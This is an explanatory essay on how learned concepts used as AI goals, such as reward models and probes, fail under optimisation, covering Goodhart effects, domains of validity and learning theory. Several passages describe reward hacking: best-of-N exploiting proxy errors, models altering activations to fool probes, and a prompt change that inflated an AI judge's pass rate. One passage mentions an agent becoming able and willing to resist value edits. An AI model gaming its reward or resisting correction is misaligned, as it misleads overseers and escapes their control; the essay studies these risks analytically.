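# Where an AI's learned concepts hold, and what happens when they are optimised beyond that

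## Learned concepts and how they become targets

A learned concept is a function fitted to examples that scores how well a situation matches an idea such as "helpful", "truthful" or "smiling". Developers use learned concepts when people can recognise something but cannot write down a rule for it. For example, people can read two answers and pick the more helpful one, and engineers can fit a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters) to thousands of such picks. The network then scores answers that no person has read.

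Some learned concepts are used only to describe things, as when a spam filter scores incoming mail. A learned concept becomes a target when a system looks for, or produces, whatever scores highest on it. The examples used to learn the concept cover a limited range of situations, and a search for high scores won't automatically stay within that range. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have long asked whether a high score outside that range still means what people intended.

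### Smiling faces as examples of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines values instead of fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, noting that rewarding a machine for average happiness might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people.

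Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that advanced would recognise expressions better than people do, and would hardly fall for a molecular smiley. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, a blog post of August 2008, took up that answer. The post imagines an AI that learns "smile" from a handful of labelled pictures and later, as a superintelligence, meets things that were not among them. Two rules fit the original labels equally well:

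| Item | Label in the examples | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
| A new smile | none | yes | yes |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | none | no | no |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |

People want rule A. Nothing in the examples favours it.

Yudkowsky supports this by counting the ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining sortings, so a learner with no prior leanings would need a label for every possible image to identify the right sorting. Real learners need far fewer labels because they have an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some rules over others, which may not match what the people labelling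 the images had in mind. The count overstates the problem, since nearly all of those sortings are gibberish that no practical learner would settle on. But rules A and B are both short and sensible, so a practical learner could settle on either.

A network can pass a test on new pictures without having learned the intended concept. Yudkowsky retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 100 photographs and held back another 100 for testing, all of which it sorted correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Their test missed this because the held-back photographs had the same pattern.

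The post also raises another problem that is easy to confuse with the molecular smileys. Suppose the AI learns exactly the set of facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak AI could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire human faces into permanent smiles. The AI would have the right concept of a smile, and the mistake would be using smiles to stand for happiness.

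By then Hibbard had revised the plan so that the AI would keep learning to recognise happiness from people's agreement. In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that this made no relevant difference, because a weak AI cannot make molecular smileys and so nobody gets the chance to mark one as "not a smile". By the time the AI can make them, it can make so many that a few human frowns count for little.

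Shane Legg, an AI researcher, raised a better objection in the comments under the 2008 post. He argued that intelligence is largely the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. It might still fill the world with faces if that were its goal, but not by mistake. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty was in specifying the goal, not in telling two things apart. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and a machine that grasps all of these abstractions still needs something to determine which one its goal refers to. Both points seem right. Legg's objection rules out a superintelligence that confuses the two concepts, but it leaves open how anyone would get the machine to aim at the one they meant.

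### Describing and choosing

The smile story has all the parts of the general problem. The *intended target*, written V, is what the people who supply the examples want the concept to track, which for Hibbard was happiness. The *proxy*, written U, is the learned concept once it is used as a goal in place of V, here the output of the smile recogniser. The letters follow *New paper* (2018), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a study of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples came from and how often each kind occurred. In the smile story, it included many ordinary faces but no nanofactories. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process selects for high U. Searching through billions of plans applies much more of it than taking the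 best of four options.

Both V and U take a situation $s$ and return a number. When people use U to describe the world, situations turn up whatever their score, and a mistake about a rare one costs a single wrong label. A system that uses U to choose does something else. It picks

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in A} U(s),$$

the highest-scoring situation in the set $A$ of those it can bring about. Suppose $A$ holds 1,000 options, U agrees with V on 999 of them, and U gives the last one a hugely inflated score. As a description, U is right 99.9% of the time. As a goal it fails every time, because the system always picks the inflated option. Average accuracy, the figure developers usually give for a classifier, is no guide here at all.

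### Reward models

In chatbots, the learned concept that serves as a goal is often held in a separate network called a reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes that score as an overall notion of "goodness" inferred from people's preferences.

The method goes back to work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or specify. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A network kept adjusting its predicted reward to fit the answers so far, while an agent acted to maximise that predicted reward and software picked new pairs of clips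 from the agent's behaviour to send to people. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though no one had written a reward function for backflips.

For language models the arithmetic is the same, with responses in place of clips. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

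Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

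One way to turn a learned score into a target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and change the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no learned concept of "good" is needed. For tasks that a program cannot check, training still relies on such a concept, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

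Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that doesn't change the language model. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. N therefore measures the optimisation pressure. RLHF has no such single number, so people use stand-ins such as how much the trained model differs from the original.

U and V already differ on everyday prompts. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, mostly by having them pick the one correct response out of four. About 70% of the prompts came from real chats. The leading model averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six kinds of task, but scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

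Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, so the reward model's training distribution changed along with the agent. They credit this with stopping the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A reward model that is fitted once and never updated lacks this protection.

### Concepts inside a network

A single network can learn many concepts. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion,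 fed the stories back in and recorded the activations. They found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The pattern for "happy" can be used to score any text for happiness, much like Hibbard's recogniser, except that the researchers only had to find a concept already in the network.

The usual tool for reading a concept out is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. In its simplest form it computes

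$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ is the concept's direction. It can also serve as a lever. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on emotion in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, takes the vectors from probes that separate pairs of emotions, rescales them to unit length, and reuses them to push the model's activations towards one emotion or the other.

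Developers have also begun to train models on scores from probes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They had Gemma answer factual questions, and a stronger model with web search labelled each claim as supported or not. They trained one set of probes to find claims and estimate how likely each was to be false. When these probes flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores supplied most of the training signal, alongside checks that the text was readable and on topic. The researchers also used the probes for best-of-N sampling. The full system was 58% less likely than the original model to produce a false claim.

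Here, V is a claim that has been properly corrected. The stronger model's verdict is a proxy for V, and the probe is a proxy for that verdict, so U and V can diverge at either step. Probes are appealing because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that theirs are roughly 90 times cheaper per rewarded intervention than the stronger model, and the probe that supplied the reward in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needed 3,766 labels, which cost $2.43.

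A model trained against a probe may learn to change its own activations so that the probe gives a high score, without behaving any better. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that only the text could change the score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) takes the same precaution with a model that writes training tasks for other models. Training can still reward text that the frozen copy misjudges.

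Prasad and colleagues also put Yudkowsky's point about rules A and B in statistical terms, saying that a flexible reward model can fit limited data in many different ways. They see an advantage in probes, which are small classifiers and so can express fewer rules. Those rules may still include one like B.

### Making an agent want "human flourishing"

Finally, a learned concept can be one of the categories in an agent's own model of the world. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, suggested in 2023 how developers might turn such a category into a goal. He presented it as the least bad plan he knew of.

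The plan assumes an agent with two parts. A world-model produces thoughts, including thoughts about possible plans, and a value function attaches to each thought a "valence", a number for how appealing it is. Byrnes explains this with the moon. If someone you admire enormously convinces you that the moon is wonderful, moon posters, moon trading cards and trips to the moon all become more attractive, because "moon" is a piece of each of those thoughts. As a rough model, the appeal of a thought is a weighted sum over its pieces:

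$$\text{appeal}(\text{plan}) \approx \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the valence of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the plan activates it.

Developers would first train the agent until it understood the world fairly well. An agent that had learned from a great deal of human language would need some concept of human flourishing to understand what people meant by the words. The developers would then look for that concept in its activations, for instance by playing it videos and noting what became active when a character said "human flourishing". This might find the wrong concept, such as *someone saying* "human flourishing", so they would also study when the candidate activations occur and what they connect to. Once satisfied, they would edit the value function to give the concept a very high valence and, perhaps, set every other valence to zero.

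An agent with no other valences might never recharge its battery. It could in principle work out that a flat battery is bad for human flourishing, but Byrnes doubts that a realistic agent could work out everything it needs to do this way. He suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while useful habits gain new ones from their contribution to flourishing. The edit has to come after the agent has learned the concept and before it is able and willing to resist.

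Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because it is a comparatively easy concept for developers to locate in an agent. The agent can learn it from watching people. But to locate the agent's concept of "I am being sincerely helpful", developers would have to identify a time when it was being sincerely helpful, and from the outside, pretending can look the same.

When the other valences are zero, the sum above has only one term. The agent then ranks plans only by how strongly they activate its concept of human flourishing, so that concept has become $U$. No person compares the options any more, and the set $A$ contains every plan the agent can think of.

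## What it means for a concept to be valid somewhere

An agent that ranks plans by a single learned concept, as in Byrnes's proposal, needs the concept to be roughly right about every plan it compares. The *domain of validity* of a proxy U is the set of situations in which its score stays close to the intended target V:

$$D_\varepsilon = \{\, s : |U(s) - V(s)| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest error people will accept. U and V must be on the same scale. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so someone has to choose one before measuring its error, for instance by setting U equal to V on one ordinary response.

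MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by the researcher Jessica Taylor, has a convenient example. Developers train a classifier to recognise cats, but their pictures show only house cats and dogs. Let V be the probability that a person would call a picture a cat, and suppose the classifier gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | V | U | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
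| House cat | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Dog | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lynx | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Lion | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the domain of validity contains the house cat and the dog. With a tolerance of 0.2, it also contains the lynx. The dog is in the domain even though it isn't a cat, because the classifier correctly gives it a low score. The lion is outside the domain at both tolerances, although a cut-off of 0.5 would correctly classify it as a cat. The boundary of the domain is therefore different from the boundary between cats and everything else.

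How much error people can accept depends on what they do with the score. Someone sorting holiday photos with a cut-off of 0.5 can live with the lion's error. A system that picks the highest-scoring option needs more. Suppose every option in the available set $A$ lies inside $D_\varepsilon$. Let $s^{*}$ be the option with the highest U, and $s'$ the one that is really best. Then

$$V(s^{*}) \ge U(s^{*}) - \varepsilon \ge U(s') - \varepsilon \ge V(s') - 2\varepsilon.$$

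The outer steps come from the definition, and the middle one holds because no option scores higher than $s^{*}$. So the system loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with a perfect choice. But a single option outside the domain can break this guarantee if its score is inflated enough, like the one bad option in 1,000 in the earlier example.

The use can also change V. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) point out in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that recipes group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. If a network learned "fruit" from botanists, the same network classifies tomatoes correctly for a biology lesson but incorrectly for a kitchen.

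### Scientific models have limits too

Scientists are used to models that hold only over some range. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, underestimates the energy by a fraction of about $\tfrac{3}{4}(v/c)^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An engineer who can accept a 1% error can use it up to about 12% of the speed of light, but one who needs the error below 0.01% can use it only up to about 1.2%. For Newton's formula for momentum, $mv$, the 1% limit is about 14% of the speed of light, so even within one theory the range depends on what people want to calculate. Models in chemistry, biology and economics have their own ranges, and a good model usually comes with some guidance about where to use it.

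That guidance can be wrong as well. Physicists can calculate the limits of Newton's equations because they can compare the results with relativity's more accurate ones. Before relativity, nothing in the equations showed the speed at which they would start to fail. A theory may also fail inside a well-tested range, at a point nobody has checked. Physicists can nearly always invent an alternative that fits every observation so far and predicts a failure there, and often the only reason to dismiss it is that it looks contrived.

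Relativity shows where Newton's formula stops being accurate, but there is no more accurate theory to check a learned concept like "helpful" against. We have to check it against people's judgements, which cover only some cases.

### Training data and average accuracy

A concept's domain of validity often overlaps with its training distribution, but the concept can also hold far from its examples. In Yudkowsky's smile story, rule B correctly excludes galaxies, even though they are nothing like the labelled pictures, but wrongly includes molecular smiley faces. Both are out of distribution, but only the smiley faces are outside rule B's domain.

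A concept can also fail on the kind of case it was learned from. In an example from the MIRI talk, people rate stories written by an AI, some of them plagiarised. Plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect, because detecting it often means searching a much larger pool of texts. Some copied stories therefore get high marks. A network trained on those marks will overrate copied stories, and more marks from the same raters won't fix this.

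A concept can also fail close to a familiar example. In an experiment the talk cites, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made a tiny change to a picture that a classifier had correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. One could argue about whether the altered picture belongs to the training distribution, since a camera would almost never produce it, but it is very close to a picture the classifier gets right.

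Average accuracy weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a concept's average error over its training distribution is 0.001, errors above 0.1 can occur in at most 1% of cases, because any more would push the average past 0.001 on their own. This is a useful limit on how often the concept fails badly, but it doesn't identify those cases, and it puts no limit on errors in situations the distribution never produces.

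### Why examples alone cannot fix the domain

A learner given two examples of the target $V(s) = s$, namely $V(0) = 0$ and $V(1) = 1$, might settle on $U(s) = s^2$, which fits both. At $s = 10$, $U$ gives 100 instead of 10. If we allow an error of up to 1, the domain of validity of $U$ runs from about −0.62 to 1.62.

Only someone who already knows V can work that out. The same two examples also fit $V(s) = s^2$, in which case U is right everywhere. Adding a third example, $V(2) = 2$, rules out $s^2$ but not $s + s(s-1)(s-2)$, which gives 730 at $s = 10$. However many examples people supply, another function always matches all of them and differs from V elsewhere. So the examples determine neither V's values elsewhere nor where a given U is valid.

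In *Inductive ambiguity*'s version of the tank story, a person shown the photographs might notice that the categories could be about tanks, the weather or brightness, and ask which one was meant, whereas an ordinary classifier just learns one of these distinctions.

The simplest rule that fits the data may be the wrong one. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with a version of the tank story in which the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They argue that a classifier can be expected to find brightness, because it is a very simple boundary. Philosophers have long disputed whether there are good grounds for thinking that simpler hypotheses lead to fewer errors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) treats the mathematics of machine learning as an obvious place to look for such grounds.

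### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory studies what a learner can infer from examples under stated assumptions. The learner searches a set $H$ of functions, called hypotheses, for a good one. Three standard settings differ in where the examples come from, and each gives a different kind of guarantee.

**Same distribution.** Here the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from one distribution. If $H$ is finite and there are $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every hypothesis in $H$ has a true error rate within

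$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its error rate on the examples. With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 1\%$, that comes to about 3 percentage points. A hypothesis that gets 1% of the examples wrong will then get at most about 4% of new cases wrong. Because the size of $H$ enters only through its logarithm, a learner can consider a great many hypotheses without needing a great many more examples. Similar results cover infinite sets of hypotheses, provided they are not too flexible.

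This guarantee concerns an average over one particular distribution. *VC Theory Overview* mentions the extreme case of a distribution that produces only one situation, where one labelled example is enough for zero error. If that situation were a single photograph of a cat, a learner trained on it could have a perfect record on that distribution, but that record would give no reason to trust the learner on a second photograph.

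The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution changes, and using the system can change the distribution. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the tank detector and disguising their tanks to look American. Spammers already do something like this when they rewrite their messages to get past spam filters.

**Online learning** drops the assumption about where cases come from. Cases arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them. The learner answers each one and then sees the correct answer. Suppose one of a million hypotheses is exactly right. The learner can take a majority vote among the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, the learner can discard at least half of these hypotheses, so it makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs and whichever cases the opponent chooses. If no hypothesis in $H$ is perfect, then for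 many kinds of $H$ there are still methods that make at most about $k\sqrt{T}$ more mistakes over $T$ rounds than the best single hypothesis, where $k$ depends on $H$.

Nobody knows when those 19 mistakes will happen. One could be on the only decision that really matters, especially if the learner has seen nothing like it before, and learning the right answer afterwards may not help.

The MIRI talk describes a variant called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which the learner can decline to give an estimate. For each picture, it either estimates the probability that a person would call it a cat, or answers "ambiguous" and gets to see a label. It loses if any estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, so in effect it has to stay inside its own domain of validity. It can do this by giving an estimate only when the hypotheses it still considers plausible agree to within $\varepsilon$.

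Avoiding mistakes this way can take many questions. Even with no noise in the labels, a learner with a million hypotheses may have to answer "ambiguous" 999,999 times, because each label might rule out only one of them. The talk also notes that the method works only for very simple sets of hypotheses and assumes that the true function is in $H$. That assumption is hard to defend for anything as complicated as the real world. If every hypothesis in $H$ is wrong about lions in the same way, they will all agree, and the learner will lose by confidently giving the wrong answer.

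In **active learning**, the learner chooses its own questions. Suppose an AI is considering four hypotheses about what people value: cancer is good, cancer is bad, years of healthy life are good, and years of healthy life are bad. It asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the answer "yes" leaves only "cancer is bad" and "years of healthy life are good". Next it asks whether killing everyone is good. That would get rid of cancer, so the answer "no" rules out "cancer is bad" and leaves only the hypothesis that years of healthy life are good. If each question rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, about 20 questions can narrow a million hypotheses to one.

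The savings can also be large in more realistic cases. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* starts with points on a line, where everything above an unknown threshold counts as positive. To get its error rate below 1 in 1,000, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels if the points are chosen at random. If it can choose which points to ask about, it needs only about 10, because it can find the threshold by repeated halving.

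But some sets of hypotheses have no question that splits them well. Suppose $H$ contains the right concept $h$ and, for every situation $s'$, a hypothesis that agrees with $h$ everywhere except at $s'$. Asking about $s'$ rules out only the hypothesis that differs from $h$ there. With the small black-and-white images in Yudkowsky's count, the learner would have to ask about every possible image. A set $H$ that contains every computer program would include hypotheses like these, because a programmer can add "except in this case" to any rule.

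Dasgupta proves a version of this for ordinary hypotheses. The points lie on a circle, and each hypothesis divides them with a straight line. One hypothesis labels every point positive. Each of $N$ others labels a different small arc negative and the rest of the circle positive. The learner can't learn about one arc by asking about another, so for some targets it needs at least $N$ labels.

Dasgupta shows that mixing in a few points of a different kind, on which the competing hypotheses disagree widely, can bring the number of labels needed back down to the logarithmic level. But the learner may have to look through an enormous number of unlabelled points to find them. Odd cases can therefore be very useful to ask about, but hard to find. The answer to "Is a molecular smiley face a smile?" would immediately distinguish Yudkowsky's rules A and B, but a learner might ask many other questions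 first, such as whether it matters that people are on mountains, before it asks whether they need to have brains.

Dasgupta's learner also aims for a low average error, so it can ignore exceptions that are rare enough. But even a rare exception falls outside the concept's domain of validity. The learner could assume that the rule without exceptions is right because it is simpler, but the same preference for simplicity favoured brightness over tanks. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that active learning methods usually assumed either very simple hypotheses or test cases from a distribution available during training. They considered both assumptions far too strong for the general case.

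### Where people have not settled what they mean

V may not have a value for every situation, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does, even where nobody knows the value. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have what he called *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies.

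Waismann imagines a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People have used the word "cat" for centuries without needing to decide whether such a creature would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Open texture is harder to remove because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. "Mother" was a usable word while the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it were normally the same person. Reproductive technology separated these roles, and the question of which woman is the *real* mother no longer had a good answer. In alignment research, *model splintering* is a name for this kind of breakdown in a concept's defining features.

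Some concepts may not have open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) quotes Waismann as limiting the claim to "most, though not of all, empirical concepts", and Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, notes that Waismann contrasted them with mathematical concepts, which have a closed texture. Many philosophers would also exempt natural kinds such as gold. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, which science can discover. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they reply that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Even if gold is exempt, that is little help with "helpful" or "human flourishing", which have no equivalent of gold's atomic number.

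*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A thought experiment about an AI chief executive shows that this separation matters a great deal for learned concepts. Developers train the AI on good and bad business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. The AI then moves the company into making teddy bears that are partly sentient because they contain tissue grown from cloned human brain cells. The company hands out prototypes at its annual shareholder meeting, and everything that follows happens as the AI planned. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and run their social media accounts very well.

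The AI may simply have the wrong concept of what makes shareholders better off. The developers used share price as a proxy for value to shareholders, but the price is now zero and no longer tracks that value. People know roughly how to check whether the shareholders are better off, which is to estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare that with the money lost.

Another question is whether it was acceptable to make the teddies. This is hard to answer partly because people lack knowledge, for example about whether the teddies suffer. But even if they learned all the missing facts, they might still disagree, or change their minds depending on whether they first compared the teddies to pets, to servants or to medical uses of human tissue. If their existing values leave the question open, V has no value for this case, so the AI's score can be neither right nor wrong.

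The definition of $D_\varepsilon$ can allow for this by including only situations where V has a value. The learned concept U returns a number for any input, whether a house cat or a sentient teddy bear, so its output doesn't show whether V has a value there.

Defining V as the probability that a person would say "yes", as in the KWIK game, hides the problem without solving it, because that probability exists even for Waismann's gigantic cat. It might be 50% because the photograph is blurry and people can't tell what the animal is, or because they can see it clearly but have never decided what to call it. A sharper photograph would fix the blur, but for the gigantic cat, or for "mother", people have to make a choice. Shapiro and Roberts say they can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational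 mother". The new terms can still have some open texture.

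## Why a search for high scores leaves the valid region

A system that picks its highest-scoring option loses at most $2\varepsilon$ if all of its options lie inside the proxy's domain of validity. A powerful search may not stay inside. The argument that it will leave, with bad results, has five premises:

1. U tracks V only in a limited region.
2. The search can reach situations outside that region.
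3. Some of those situations score higher on U than anything inside it.
4. The search favours high U.
5. V is low in those situations.

The argument's last premise is necessary because leaving the domain isn't harmful in itself. V could be higher than U there. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where selection for a high score leads into a region where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds.

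### A worked example

Suppose each situation is a single number $x$, with $U(x) = x$ and

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ 9 - 2x & \text{if } x > 3 \end{cases}$$

Up to 3, U equals V. Beyond 3, V falls by 2 for every 1 that U rises. With a tolerance of 0.3, the domain of validity ends at 3.1. The candidates are random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the system keeps the one with the highest U.

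U would do very well on most ordinary tests. Only about one candidate in 740 lies above 3, the average error is about 0.001, and the correlation between U and V is 0.999. Developers who checked U on 100 random candidates would have an 87% chance of finding no error at all. Here is what happens when the system selects on U:

| Number of candidates | Typical best U | V at that point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
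| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.52 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | −0.72 | 5.58 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 raises V by about 1, even though the typical winner is by then slightly outside the domain. Increasing it to a million erases that gain and leaves V below 0, which is roughly what a random candidate would give. The typical winner reaches the peak of V at about 450 candidates. U rises throughout, so someone who tracked only U would miss the decline in V.

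Random sampling reaches extreme scores slowly. A thousand times more candidates moved the typical winner only from 3.24 to 4.86. A system that could build any situation could go straight to $x = 100$, where V is −191.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar set-up with scored responses. The researchers changed the proxy scores of the top-scoring responses so that better responses got lower scores, and left every other score equal to the true reward. Larger values of N made best-of-N more likely to go wrong. This was almost inevitable given how they built the scores, but they had to corrupt only the top of the range to cause it.

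### Where the premises can fail

No finite set of examples determines V everywhere else, so developers can't rule out that U tracks V only in a limited region. This doesn't prove that U has errors, or that its errors matter, since an error matters only if it changes which option scores highest. If U equals V plus 10 everywhere, it is never within a tolerance of 1, but it ranks every option exactly as V does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that best-of-N with such a proxy cannot produce a systematic decline in V.

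In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a general reason to expect such errors. They measure how many bits of information a proxy contains about what its designer wants. That number can't exceed the size, in bits, of the data set from which the agent built the proxy. They argue that a safe proxy in a complex environment would need an impractically large number of bits.

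Some searches **can reach situations outside the region** more easily than others. Best-of-N returns only responses that the original model can write. A language model gives almost any string of text some probability, but many strings are too unlikely to appear in practice. If a model writes a response that fools the reward model once in a million tries, best of 16 has about a 0.0016% chance of finding one, and best of a million has a 63% chance. Best of 16 is usually safe because it is unlikely to find such a response, just as Yudkowsky's weak AI is safe because it cannot make molecular smiley faces. Training that changes the model's parameters can make the same response common.

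Wahi stresses that a proxy can have large errors close to the model's normal behaviour, so the search may not have to go far to find them. In one case Wahi reports, an automated change to a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

**Some outside situations may score higher than anything inside**, but this is not guaranteed. The cat classifier scored the lion below the house cat, so a search for cats would not end at the lion. The main reason for concern is that unfamiliar situations vastly outnumber familiar ones, and a learned function scores them all. If there are a million situations outside the domain for each one inside, and scores are spread similarly in both groups, the highest score is almost certainly outside. This won't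 happen if the function gives low scores to anything unfamiliar. It also may not happen if scores have a ceiling, as probabilities do, because a real smile and a molecular one might then get the same top score.

**The search favours high U.** This is true by definition when a system takes the maximum, but real systems only approximate that. A program may stop at a good enough score, and training may never find some high-scoring behaviour. Developers also often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. A weaker search can give a better result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The 450 candidates in the worked example are a small version of this.

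The premise that **V is low in those situations** is the hardest to support in general. One common reason V is low is competition for resources. A comment under *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example in which, in this notation, $V = x + 2y$ and $U = x$. People have only seen $y = 10$, so they haven't noticed that $y$ matters. They start at $x = 2$, where V is 22, and raising $x$ to 10 raises V to 30. But $x$ and $y$ share a resource that limits their sum to 20. Once $x$ passes 10, each extra unit of $x$ reduces $y$ by one, so at $x = 20$, $y$ is 0 and V is 20, lower than at the start.

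Marklund and colleagues prove a more drastic version, in which, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy does worse than an agent that knows nothing. For example, a robot with an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and people would probably not survive that. One of the proof's conditions is that maximising an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting in ignorance, so the researchers assume much of their conclusion. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can rearrange the world, but much less so for a chatbot choosing among 16 answers.

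### The optimizer's curse

Selection causes a milder problem even inside the domain. Suppose U equals V plus random noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative for any given option. For the option with the highest U, the noise is probably positive, which makes its score too high. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Manheim and Garrabrant call it *regressional Goodhart* and say that it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

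For normal distributions, the average overestimate is

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of U, $h^2$ is the share of U's variance that comes from real differences in V, and $\kappa_N$ is the typical best of N standard normal draws. Here $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}$. With 1,000 candidates, the winner has a score of about 4.58 and a true value of about 2.29.

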